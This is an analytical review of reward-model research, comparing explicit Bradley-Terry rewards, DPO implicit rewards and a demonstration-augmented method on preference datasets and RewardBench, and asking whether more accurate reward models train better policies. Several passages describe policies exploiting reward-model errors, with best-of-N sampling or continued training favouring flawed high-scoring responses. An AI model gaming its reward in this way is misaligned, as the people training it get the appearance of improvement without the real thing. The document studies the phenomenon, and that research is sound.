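Lin and colleagues trained each reward model on one of the first three datasets, then measured its pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from the other five. They repeated the training with three random seeds, which gives 27 runs for each objective.

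They also tuned the training settings separately for each objective. For the explicit reward they tried three learning rates and one to three passes over the data, and for DPO they tried three values of β as well. Unlike the developers on the public leaderboard, they used the same criterion for both objectives, keeping the settings that ranked held-out UltraFeedback pairs most accurately.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

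The table gives average accuracies over the three seeds, in per cent:

| Starting model | Trained on | Same source, DPO | Same source, explicit | Other sources, DPO | Other sources, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
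| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

On pairs from the training source, neither objective has an advantage. The explicit reward scored higher in 14 of 27 runs (52%), and the averages are 76.7 for DPO and 76.6 for the explicit reward. On the other sources, the explicit reward scored higher more than 90% of the time. It leads in all nine rows, averaging 66.3 against 63.5 for DPO.

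When Gemma-7B is trained on HH-RLHF, the DPO reward beats the Bradley-Terry reward by 3.6 points on held-out HH-RLHF pairs but trails it by 2.0 points on everything else. A developer who ran the usual check, comparing the two rewards on a held-out part of the training data, would therefore pick the one that does worse on other data. The same happens with Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B trained on Arena.

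If the two objectives were equally good, the explicit reward would lead in all nine rows by chance about one time in 500. The rows share test sets and training data, so the true odds are less extreme, but chance is still a poor explanation for the overall pattern. It could explain some individual rows. For Gemma-7B trained on Arena, the explicit reward leads by one point, but its accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.1 points across seeds.

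The gap is also small compared with the effect of the new data. Moving to other sources lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 10.4 points on average and DPO's by 13.2, so most of the loss would remain whichever objective the developer chose.

Model size has no clear effect on the gap. The average gap on other sources falls from 3.7 points with Gemma-2B to 1.4 with Gemma-7B, but it is 3.2 with Mistral-7B, which is about as large as Gemma-7B.

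### Where the gap is large

Lin and colleagues report a mean drop of 3% and a maximum of 7% in their abstract. The mean agrees with the table. The source of the maximum is less clear, since the largest gap in the paper's accuracy tables for the six datasets is 5.0 points. The 7% may refer to a single test set for one of the larger models, or to a RewardBench average on which DPO trails by 6.9 points.

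Results for individual test sets are available for Gemma-2B. The figures below are the explicit reward's accuracy minus DPO's, in percentage points, so a negative number means that DPO did better:

| Trained on | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | WebGPT | Summaries | Nectar | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | −0.8 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −1.0 | same source |
| HH-RLHF | 3.8 | same source | −0.1 | −1.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
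| UltraFeedback | same source | 1.2 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

DPO wins 4 of the 15 comparisons, each by a small margin. The 90% win rate for the explicit reward therefore probably counts each run's average over five test sets. The gap averages only 2.1 points across these 15 comparisons, whereas the summary table gives Gemma-2B an average gap of 3.7. Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference. The detailed figures may come from a single seed, in which case a gap of a point or two in this table means little.

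They attribute the large gaps for the model trained on HH-RLHF to heavy distribution shifts, noting that both the prompts and the responses differ in Nectar and Arena. Nectar is a doubtful example because it takes some of its prompts from HH-RLHF and some from UltraFeedback. On Nectar, the explicit reward led by 5.0 points after training on HH-RLHF and by 4.3 points after training on UltraFeedback, so it seems to have a clear advantage even when many prompts are familiar and mainly the responses are new. That would fit Razin and colleagues' finding that implicit rewards depend more on the exact wording of responses.

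The datasets also differ in who labelled them and by what criteria. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar, and people labelled the rest, some for harmlessness and some for summary quality. On HH-RLHF pairs, the Gemma-2B rewards trained on Arena or UltraFeedback reached 52 to 58% accuracy, compared with about 70% for those trained on HH-RLHF. Part of that drop may reflect different opinions about what makes a response better, which no reward could predict from its training data, rather than a failure to generalise. This affects both objectives, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

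On RewardBench's Prior Sets, which include data similar to HH-RLHF and the summaries, some DPO models trailed classifiers by more than 20 points. With matched training, the explicit reward's lead on similar data ranged from −1.3 to 3.5 points. The matched results come from one small model, but they suggest that the objective accounts for only a small part of the leaderboard gap.

### Changing only the prompts or only the responses

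In two further tests, Lin and colleagues tried to separate the kinds of shift that the six datasets mix together. Both tests used Gemma-2B.

For prompt shift, they trained on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The same group of labellers judged both sets, so their standards should have stayed roughly constant. For response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and replaced the responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote one new set, and a version of Llama 3 8B that had gone through several rounds of DPO wrote another. GPT-4 then labelled the new pairs using the original dataset's procedure.

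The explicit reward did better under both kinds of shift. The response test is easier to interpret because the prompts, the judge and the judging procedure stay the same. In the prompt test, the responses change too, because summaries of news articles use different words from summaries of Reddit posts about relationships. A reward that relied on familiar wording would do worse in both tests, so the results don't show that new prompts alone are a particular problem for DPO.

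The response test also comes closest to how developers use reward models, which often score answers from a policy that did not write the training responses.

### RewardBench and the Arena reversal

Lin and colleagues also ran their Gemma-2B rewards on the four main sections of RewardBench:

| Trained on | Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | DPO | 95.8 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 73.6 | 60.1 |
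| Arena | Explicit | 89.6 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 62.0 | 56.3 |
| HH-RLHF | DPO | 65.6 | 47.7 | 68.2 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| HH-RLHF | Explicit | 89.3 | 40.4 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 68.5 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 93.8 | 39.1 | 50.5 | 71.7 | 63.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Explicit | 95.8 | 46.6 | 52.4 | 83.0 | 69.4 |

The explicit reward leads DPO by 6.9 points after training on HH-RLHF and by 5.7 after training on UltraFeedback, but DPO leads by 3.8 after training on Arena. The Arena result is surprising because the ranking reverses with the choice of test. On the preference datasets, the explicit reward trained on Arena was 3.0 points ahead.

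Lin and colleagues conjecture that the reversal may be related to RewardBench's two chat sections, since Arena consists of chat. The section scores give this little support. DPO leads by 6.2 points in Chat and 1.6 in Chat Hard, but by 11.6 in Reasoning, which contributes most of the difference between the averages. Without the two chat sections, DPO would still lead by 3.6 points. Lin and colleagues also note the Reasoning result and call for more research on it, since DPO trailed in Reasoning after training on each of the other two datasets.

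The Arena result could be partly noise. Lin and colleagues report scores to two decimals, and every DPO score matches a whole number of correct pairs out of 96 in Chat, 128 in Chat Hard, 192 in Safety and 368 in Reasoning. Those totals are about a quarter of the pairs in each section, so the researchers may have scored the DPO rewards on only part of the benchmark. If so, the difference between two averages has a standard error of nearly two points, not counting variation between training runs. DPO's lead after Arena is about twice that standard error, while the explicit reward's two leads are more than three times as large as it and so less likely to be noise.

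However, Liu and colleagues found a similar result in their RM-Bench comparison of Tulu models, where the DPO reward trained on Chatbot Arena data beat the matching classifier by 5.3 points, the largest of its four leads. This result came from 13-billion-parameter models and a different test, so Arena data may really suit DPO better than other datasets do. Neither paper establishes why. Dataset size could be the reason, since Arena is the smallest of the three datasets that Lin and colleagues trained on, but the theory by Shi and colleagues predicts that scarce data should favour the explicit reward.

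Both Arena rewards were also poor. They ranked only about a third of Safety pairs correctly, well below chance, which could happen if Arena's voters usually preferred answers over refusals. None of the six rewards reached 50% in Chat Hard. When two rewards are this poor, a gap of a few points between them is weak evidence about which objective a developer should use to build a good one.

### Passes over the data and the choice of β

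The chosen settings gave the explicit reward one pass over the data and DPO two, at a fifth of the learning rate. The search results for Gemma-7B show how much this could matter on familiar data:

| Passes | Best explicit accuracy | Best DPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.4 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 81.2 | 80.5 |

Training both objectives for the same number of passes would hardly have changed the result on UltraFeedback. We can't tell from the search whether the same is true for unfamiliar data, because Lin and colleagues reported only held-out UltraFeedback accuracy for the rejected settings. A second pass gives a model more opportunity to memorise details of the training responses, which might reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data without harming it on pairs similar to the training data.

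The same concern applies to β. The search selected 0.03, which lets the policy move much further from the reference model than the usual 0.1. With β at 0.1 and three passes, DPO reached 80.4% in the search, 0.1 points below the selected setting. Keeping the policy closer to the reference might have improved generalisation with almost the same accuracy on familiar data, but the paper doesn't test this. The reported gap is for DPO tuned for held-out accuracy, and other settings might narrow it.

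Lin and colleagues searched for settings only with the Gemma models on UltraFeedback and used the results everywhere else, so the settings may suit Mistral-7B, or the much smaller Arena dataset, less well. The data cover chat, instruction following and summarisation in English. RewardBench's Reasoning section was their only test of mathematics and code, and they trained no reward on such data.

### Comparisons since 2024

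Other papers often repeat the conclusion that implicit rewards generalise less well. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes this weaker generalisation as a critical challenge for DPO. Razin and colleagues cite two earlier observations of the gap, the study by Lin and colleagues and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025). The evidence is more limited than the number of citations suggests, because few researchers have trained both rewards under matched conditions.

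The experiments by Razin and colleagues come closest to replicating those of Lin and colleagues. Razin and colleagues also found a gap between explicit and implicit rewards, but in a different place. Their explicit rewards scored 10.6 points higher on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, where Lin and colleagues found gaps of only 2.7, 2.6 and −0.1 points. Different starting models and training settings could explain this, and a gap that varies this much between two careful studies can't be a fixed property of the objectives.

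The two studies also conflict on reasoning. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards trained on UltraFeedback were 9.9 points better on mathematics and code, whereas in the other study, the Gemma-2B implicit reward trained on the same data was 11.2 points worse in RewardBench's Reasoning section. The tests overlap, since Razin and colleagues used RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs and another set of mathematics problems. DPO also did better on RM-Bench, which emphasises these subjects. It therefore remains unsettled, even for small models, whether implicit rewards are better or worse at judging solutions.

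*RMGAP*, from May 2026, provides a more recent comparison. Each of its 1,097 test items has four acceptable answers in different styles and several prompts, each written so that only one of the answers fits. A reward model therefore can't succeed by always preferring one style. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, which calls for a terse, formal answer, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which calls for a chattier one.

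Two of the tested models, an explicit reward model and a DPO model, belong to the Tulu 3 family and share the same 8-billion-parameter starting model:

| Test | Explicit | DPO | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, Chat | 65.1 | 56.4 | 50 |
| Pairs, Writing | 62.4 | 56.0 | 50 |
| Pairs, Reasoning | 59.2 | 54.1 | 50 |
| Pairs, Safety | 63.9 | 55.0 | 50 |
| Pairs, average | 62.7 | 55.4 | 50 |
| Best of four, average | 39.3 | 31.1 | 25 |

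The explicit model leads in every domain, by 7.3 points on average. The paper establishes that both models began from the same starting model, but it doesn't establish that they were trained on the same preference pairs, so they are less closely matched than the models in the earlier experiments. The Reasoning row also doesn't help settle the dispute about mathematics and code, because all its answers are correct and the reward model is tested on whether it recognises which style the prompt asks for.

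The gap between explicit and implicit rewards still appears in 2025 and 2026 results on tests of general preferences, sometimes at more than twice the average size that Lin and colleagues reported. It has not appeared on every benchmark, and RM-Bench remains a direct counterexample. None of these comparisons used a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and the strongest reward models on current leaderboards have no published DPO counterpart trained on the same data.

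## The three objectives compared on RewardBench

Only one known experiment compares a Bradley-Terry reward, a DPO reward and a demonstration-augmented reward. Li and colleagues ran it in 2024 to test AIHF, their method for fitting one reward to both preferences and demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues report the same numbers, to two decimals, in their 2026 survey. The survey adds some detail about the training, but it does not independently confirm the results because the two papers share authors.

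All three rewards start from mistral-7b-sft-beta, a version of Mistral 7B already trained with SFT on UltraChat. The preference data are 61,100 pairs from UltraFeedback, and the demonstrations come from a version of UltraChat with 208,000 dialogues. Because the SFT stage used UltraChat, the demonstrations influence every row of the table to some extent. The AIHF row therefore tests whether using them again in the reward loss helps.

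| Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.4 | 55.92 | 64.14 | 47.33 | 51.21 |
| Bradley-Terry | 95.11 | 56.58 | 63.69 | 69.22 | 71.15 |
| AIHF | 94.41 | 55.37 | 63.98 | 76.75 | 72.63 |

DPO's Chat score can be calculated from its average and its other three scores, and it corresponds to 134 correct pairs out of 358. Li and colleagues conclude that AIHF gives a significantly better reward than both alternatives, especially on reasoning tasks.

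### The DPO score in Chat

DPO trails Bradley-Terry by 20 points on average, but this gap is probably weak evidence about either objective. Most of it comes from Chat, an easy section where random guessing would get about 179 pairs right, with a standard deviation of 9 or 10. The DPO reward got 134 right, almost five standard deviations lower, so it tends to prefer the worse answer.

Other DPO models trained on UltraFeedback don't show this pattern. Zephyr-7b-beta, which has the same starting model and preference dataset, scored 95.3 in Chat and 77.9 in Reasoning. The much smaller Gemma-2B model that Lin and colleagues trained with DPO scored 93.75 in Chat. Their Mistral experiments are even closer to a replication, because they also started from mistral-7b-sft-beta and trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues didn't test those models on RewardBench, but the DPO reward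 trailed the explicit one by only 2.8 points on five other preference datasets.

The DPO model's poor RewardBench result seems more likely to come from a fault in the scoring than from a fault in the training, if the same model was also tested on the Open LLM Leaderboard. On that set of six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the DPO policy of Li and colleagues averaged 63.19%, compared with 59.46% for the starting model and 61.68% for zephyr-7b-beta. This gain doesn't rule out failed training, because a policy can improve while its implicit reward stays poor.

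That fault could be the use of the wrong reference model. Lambert and colleagues found that a similar but incorrect reference model reduced accuracy to roughly chance, and the DPO average here is 51.2. Omitting the reference model is a less likely cause, because doing so lowered zephyr-7b-beta's Chat score by only 9.2 points. Both papers give the correct formula for the implicit reward, and the survey names the SFT model as the reference, so any mistake would have to be in how the researchers ran the evaluation. These explanations are inferred from the pattern of scores, and neither paper discusses the Chat result.

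DPO would rank first if zephyr-7b-beta replaced the DPO row. Zephyr-7b-beta averages 74.2 on these four sections, 1.6 points above AIHF and 3.1 above Bradley-Terry. That comparison would also be unfair, because its developers chose their own training settings and released it as a chatbot. But it shows that DPO can produce a far better reward than the one in the DPO row from this starting model and preference dataset. The table therefore gives no usable estimate of how DPO compares with the other two objectives. Li and colleagues also included zephyr-7b-beta in their comparison of policies, where they describe it as the RLHF model, although Hugging Face trained it with DPO.

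### A lead from one section

AIHF scores 1.5 points higher than Bradley-Terry on average. It leads by 7.5 points in Reasoning and 0.3 in Safety, but trails by 0.7 in Chat and 1.2 in Chat Hard. Without Reasoning, Bradley-Terry would average 71.8 and AIHF 71.3.

AIHF ranks only two or three fewer pairs correctly in Chat and five or six fewer in Chat Hard, so these differences mean little. In Safety, all three rewards score about 64, slightly below the 66 that a reward would get by always preferring the refusal. The Safety score therefore doesn't show whether any of them can distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones.

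Li and colleagues averaged three training runs in their experiments with smaller language models and simulated robots, but they report single values without error bars for this table. If the two rewards made independent errors, the choice of test pairs alone would give the difference between their averages a standard error of about 1.2 points, nearly as large as the lead. The true standard error is probably smaller, because both rewards will tend to fail on the same difficult pairs.

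The Reasoning gain is harder to attribute to chance. The same calculation gives a standard error of 1.8 points for that section, which might be too low because the 984 code pairs contain only 164 distinct problems, each in six programming languages. But even if a reward always got all six versions of a problem right or all six wrong, the standard error would be 2.9 points, and the gain is more than 2.5 times that.

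Variation between training runs is a separate source of error. Lin and colleagues trained explicit reward models from mistral-7b-sft-beta on UltraFeedback with three seeds, and the models' average accuracy on five other datasets had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which suggests fairly stable training. A single section of RewardBench could vary more than that average, though, and half of the Reasoning score depends on 447 mathematics pairs.

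### The same loss on more pairs

For the AIHF reward in the table, Zeng and colleagues took all the rejected responses for the UltraChat prompts from the base model, so the reward didn't come from the full alternating algorithm. (They call the base model "mistral-7b-stf-full" here, which doesn't match the name of the starting model and may be a slip.) The result is therefore evidence about the combined loss and not about the alternation.

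The group had some grounds for this shortcut. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, which learns rewards from demonstrations alone, separated the two steps completely, training the reward on the whole dataset and only then training the policy. One such round was enough to beat SFT with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. However, that result concerns the policy's output and doesn't show whether more rounds would change the reward's accuracy.

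Without the alternation, Bradley-Terry and AIHF apply essentially the same loss to different datasets. Bradley-Terry uses 61,100 judged pairs, and AIHF adds pairs whose labels depend only on who wrote the response.

The papers don't give the number of source-labelled pairs added in this experiment or the weight on them. If the researchers used all 208,000 demonstrations, the AIHF reward model trained on 4.4 times as many pairs as the Bradley-Terry one, and the added pairs made up 77% of the total. The researchers selected 50,000 UltraChat examples for the self-play version of AIHF, which trains a policy directly. If they used the same number here, the AIHF reward model trained on 1.8 times as many pairs as the Bradley-Terry one.

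### Possible causes of the Reasoning gain

More training is the simplest explanation. Extra pairs add updates, which would help if the Bradley-Terry reward hadn't finished learning from its 61,100 pairs. The only learning rate Li and colleagues give for their 7-billion-parameter models is 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate Lin and colleagues selected for explicit rewards. If the reward models also used this rate, the Bradley-Terry baseline may have been undertrained. This evidence is only suggestive, because Lin and colleagues found that reducing the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ lowered the score on familiar data by only 0.3 points, and they didn't test anything as low as 5 × 10⁻⁷ for explicit rewards.

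The baseline looks weak compared with other models. The Gemma-2B explicit reward that Lin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0 in Reasoning, and zephyr-7b-beta's implicit reward scored 77.9. Both beat AIHF's 76.75 without any demonstration pairs in the preference loss. Gemma-2B is a different starting model, and Lin and colleagues list a much larger version of UltraFeedback (340,000 pairs). Still, these scores show a reward can reach AIHF's level in Reasoning from preferences alone. AIHF may have made up for a poor baseline rather than added something preference data lack.

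Authorship might also matter. RewardBench's mathematics pairs compare human solutions with incorrect ones from GPT-4, while AIHF's added pairs compare responses from OpenAI's Turbo models with those from a Mistral model. Simply favouring OpenAI's style can't explain the gain, because it would lower accuracy on the mathematics pairs. A reward could benefit from learning to penalise flaws that are common in a weaker model's writing, such as repetition or steps that don't follow, if GPT-4's incorrect solutions shared those flaws. That would be partly a real improvement in judgment, and it would be hard to separate from a preference for human prose.

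Li and colleagues report only a combined score for mathematics and code, which count equally. Separate scores would narrow the possible explanations for the gain. If only one of the two improved, its accuracy must have risen by 15 points, which is about 67 more correct pairs in mathematics or about 148 in code. A gain in code would count against the authorship explanation, because the two programs in a pair often differ by only one or two tokens.

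Their explanation is that demonstrations contain information about preferences that the judged pairs miss. This is plausible for correctness. If the Turbo models' answers are right more often than the Mistral model's, pairs that favour them will, on average, favour correct answers. However, UltraChat is a collection of general dialogues, and some of UltraFeedback's prompts already come from it, so the demonstrations don't obviously add much mathematics or code. If the AIHF reward measured quality better in general, it should also have improved on Chat Hard, where the Bradley-Terry reward left plenty of room for improvement, but it scored slightly lower.

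The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Extra training requires the fewest assumptions, since the AIHF reward was certainly trained on more pairs, but that only makes it more plausible.

### Rewards from demonstrations alone

Zeng and colleagues also tested rewards that use no preference data. They again started from mistral-7b-sft-beta and used UltraChat, this time to compare three ways of scoring RewardBench pairs:

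| Method | Score for a response |
|---|---|
| IRL | Output of a separate reward model, trained to score demonstrations above the policy's responses |
| SPIN | Log-ratio between the SPIN policy and the SFT model |
| SFT | Log-probability under the SFT model |

The IRL reward was reportedly more accurate than the other two. In this experiment, each IRL iteration took its rejected responses from the current IRL policy, so training followed the alternating algorithm more closely than it did in the three-way comparison. The result supports the claim that a developer can learn something about preferences without any judged pairs, by contrasting demonstrations with a model's own output.

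It is weaker evidence that IRL is the best way to do this. The SFT score is easy to beat because it has no reference model to correct for length and wording. SPIN is a stronger baseline because its score includes a reference model.

But SPIN's score has the same form as the DPO reward that did so badly in Chat, and it uses the same SFT model as its reference. If a scoring fault caused the DPO result, it could have lowered SPIN's accuracy too. The choice of SPIN round also matters, because a second-round reward would come from a policy that training had damaged. On MT-Bench, the SPIN policy scored 6.16 out of ten after one round but 3.29 after two, compared with 5.37 for the starting model.

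An explicit reward trained once on samples from the SFT model would have been a useful addition. Comparing it with the IRL reward would show the effect of fresh samples, and comparing it with SPIN would show the effect of a separate scoring network.

### The missing controls

The three-way table varies both the form of the reward and the training data. Separating them requires four models:

| Form of reward | Preference pairs only | Preference pairs and demonstrations |
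|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Bradley-Terry, 71.15 | AIHF, 72.63 |
| Implicit | DPO, 51.21 (suspect) | No RewardBench score |

Li and colleagues had already trained models that could fill the empty cell. They trained their Direct AIHF and Self-Play AIHF policies on UltraFeedback and UltraChat with DPO-style losses, and each policy defines an implicit reward relative to the SFT model. They published the policies' Open LLM Leaderboard scores but not the accuracy of their rewards. Self-Play AIHF would be the closer match because it also treats the model's own samples as rejected responses. It could be scored without further training, but the scoring procedure would need checking first.

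The AIHF gain also needs a control for the amount of data. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, which gives six pairs per prompt and up to 384,000 pairs before removing ties. Li and colleagues used a version with about one pair per prompt, so they could have trained a Bradley-Terry reward on as many pairs as the AIHF reward without collecting new responses. If that reward matched AIHF in Reasoning, the gain there would not require demonstrations. Matching the number of pairs would match the number of updates but not exactly the amount of information, because pairs from the same prompt overlap.

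Another control would make pairs the way AIHF does, but without UltraChat. It would use the chosen responses in UltraFeedback as demonstrations and new samples from the base model as the rejected responses. Any improvement from these pairs would have to come from the contrast with the model's own output, since the chosen responses were already in the preference data. If only the UltraChat pairs helped, that would be better evidence that the demonstrations themselves are valuable.

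No independent group is known to have repeated the three-way comparison. Lin and colleagues partially check the first column of the table, but no similar check exists for the AIHF reward. Compute is unlikely to be the obstacle. Lin and colleagues estimate that training a 7-billion-parameter explicit reward model on about 100,000 UltraFeedback samples takes 36 GPU-hours on A100s. At that rate, training on all 269,000 pairs would take about 97 GPU-hours, or roughly half a day on the eight GPUs that Li and colleagues used.

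## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

AIHF's reward scored 1.5 points above the Bradley-Terry reward on RewardBench. Developers care about such a lead mainly because they expect a more accurate reward model to train a better policy. That is reasonable, since a policy that maximises the wrong reward learns the wrong behaviour, but pairwise accuracy doesn't measure several properties of a reward that affect training.

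### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Benchmark accuracy ignores the size of the margins. It also ignores the policy being trained, because benchmarks take their responses from other models, while in reinforcement learning the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five explicit Bradley-Terry reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, using different mixes of the dataset's own pairs and pairs sampled from the policy they were about to train. The reward model trained only on the dataset's pairs ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 58.7% of the policy's pairs. The one trained only on the policy's pairs ranked 63.0% and 66.0% correctly. A benchmark made of other models' answers would therefore favour the first reward model by about 13 points, although the second is better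 at ranking the responses it would score in training.

Accuracy also averages over all pairs, while optimisation selects the responses with the highest scores. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all unflawed responses, and the reward model ranks all other pairs correctly. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed response, so accuracy is still about 98%. But best-of-16 sampling returns a flawed response 15% of the time, and best-of-64 sampling 47% of the time. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because each update makes the flawed responses more common.

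Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found this kind of over-optimisation in existing reward models. They collected 32 solutions per problem from each of several language models and had reward models pick the best solution from a growing number of candidates. On programming problems, many reward models began to pick worse programs as the number of candidates rose.

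### A perfectly accurate reward that trains slowly

Reward variance measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the responses that the current policy tends to write. It is the average squared distance between a response's reward and the policy's mean reward. In this example, a policy almost always gives answer A or answer B:

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
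|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.495 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.495 | 0 | 0.98 | −1 |
| C | 0.01 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The accurate reward model ranks all three pairs correctly. The less accurate one reverses B and C, so it ranks two of the three correctly. Both models' rewards span the full range from −1 to 1.

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per answer, its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities. With a learning rate of 1 and no KL penalty, a policy-gradient step changes each logit by π(y) × [r(y) − average reward]. Under the accurate reward model, the average reward is 0.97, so A's logit rises by 0.015 and B's by 0.005, and A's probability goes from 49.5% to 49.8%. Under the less accurate model, the average reward is 0, so A's logit rises by 0.495 and B's falls by the same amount, and A's probability goes from 49.5% to 72.3%.

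The accurate reward model's scores differ mainly between C and the other responses, but the policy hardly ever writes C. The variance of its scores under the policy is therefore only 0.04, compared with 0.99 for the less accurate model. Multiplying all its scores by a large constant would speed up training but also weaken any KL penalty relative to the reward.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. They also prove that, for policies with one logit per response, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward and fast with one that misranks almost every pair. In the fast case, the reward scores one good response far above all the others, so misranking the rest does little harm.

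These theorems show that such rewards exist but don't show that they are common. At almost any level of accuracy, some rewards train a policy well and others train it badly. Accuracy matters more in best-of-N sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and relabelled the UltraFeedback pairs with it. They trained a policy based on Pythia-2.8B with each of their five reward models. They also used a flattened version of the true reward, which preserves its ranking but reduces the distances between scores. All rewards were on a common scale:

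| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with policy samples | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

Across the first six rewards, variance correlated at 0.83 with the policy's gain in true reward after one pass over the prompts. Accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.28 with that gain, and accuracy on UltraFeedback at −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94.

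The negative figures don't mean that accuracy harms the policy. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five trained reward models in the same order. Only the flattened reward, which the researchers built for this purpose, separates the two measures. For reward models that developers would actually train, accuracy on the policy's responses may also be a good guide. The paper's rank correlations imply that the reward model with 50% policy samples produced the best policy and the one with none produced the worst, behind even the flattened reward. The model with no policy samples was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback, the measure closest to an ordinary benchmark.

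In the first couple of passes, several of the trained reward models improved the policy faster than the true reward did. With longer training, their gains levelled off sooner than the true reward's and could reverse, as the policy began to exploit their errors. A developer can therefore tolerate a less accurate reward model for a short training run than for a long one.

Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If two reward models each favour a different excellent answer, a policy that often writes the first answer will learn quickly from the reward model that favours it and very slowly from the other. Razin and colleagues tested this by training several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed from policy to policy. The lowest-scoring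 one, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and increased its own reward the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward. So no single leaderboard ranking can identify the best reward model for every policy, although a very low score is still a reason for caution.

### Benchmark scores and human votes

Simulated preferences make such experiments affordable, but they leave out the people the policy is supposed to satisfy. Frick and colleagues had people compare the policies instead. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each one to score 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of the same 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response from a randomly selected rank became the rejected one. They then used DPO to train one policy on each reward model's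 labels. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes between these policies and a few untrained baselines, without knowing which model had written which answer.

The table gives each policy's Arena score, along with the reward model's average accuracy on five sets of tasks with checkable answers:

| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable tasks | Arena score of the policy |
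|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
| None (original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 1172 |

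Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. On the usual Elo scale, the best policy would beat the worst 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement over the original model. One of these four, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had the best average on RM-Bench in 2024. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, came last.

For these models, Frick and colleagues report a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the human votes. Their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), predicted the votes better. It combines the checkable tasks with 16,038 earlier Arena votes between answers from 20 strong models. Pairwise accuracy on these earlier votes was the best predictor of a policy's score. Measures of whether a reward model ranks the 20 models correctly overall had almost no predictive value. Accuracy predicted the score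 better still, with a correlation of up to 0.80, when the researchers gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. This makes sense if a policy exploits the kinds of prompt its reward model judges badly.

A reward model's accuracy can predict training results when the test resembles the eventual use. DPO uses only the reward model's labels, not the distances between its scores, so low reward variance can't slow training here as it does with policy gradients. The predictor and the outcome also both came from Arena users' votes. Adjusting the final votes for answer style slightly lowered their correlations with the earlier Arena votes, but not with the checkable tasks.

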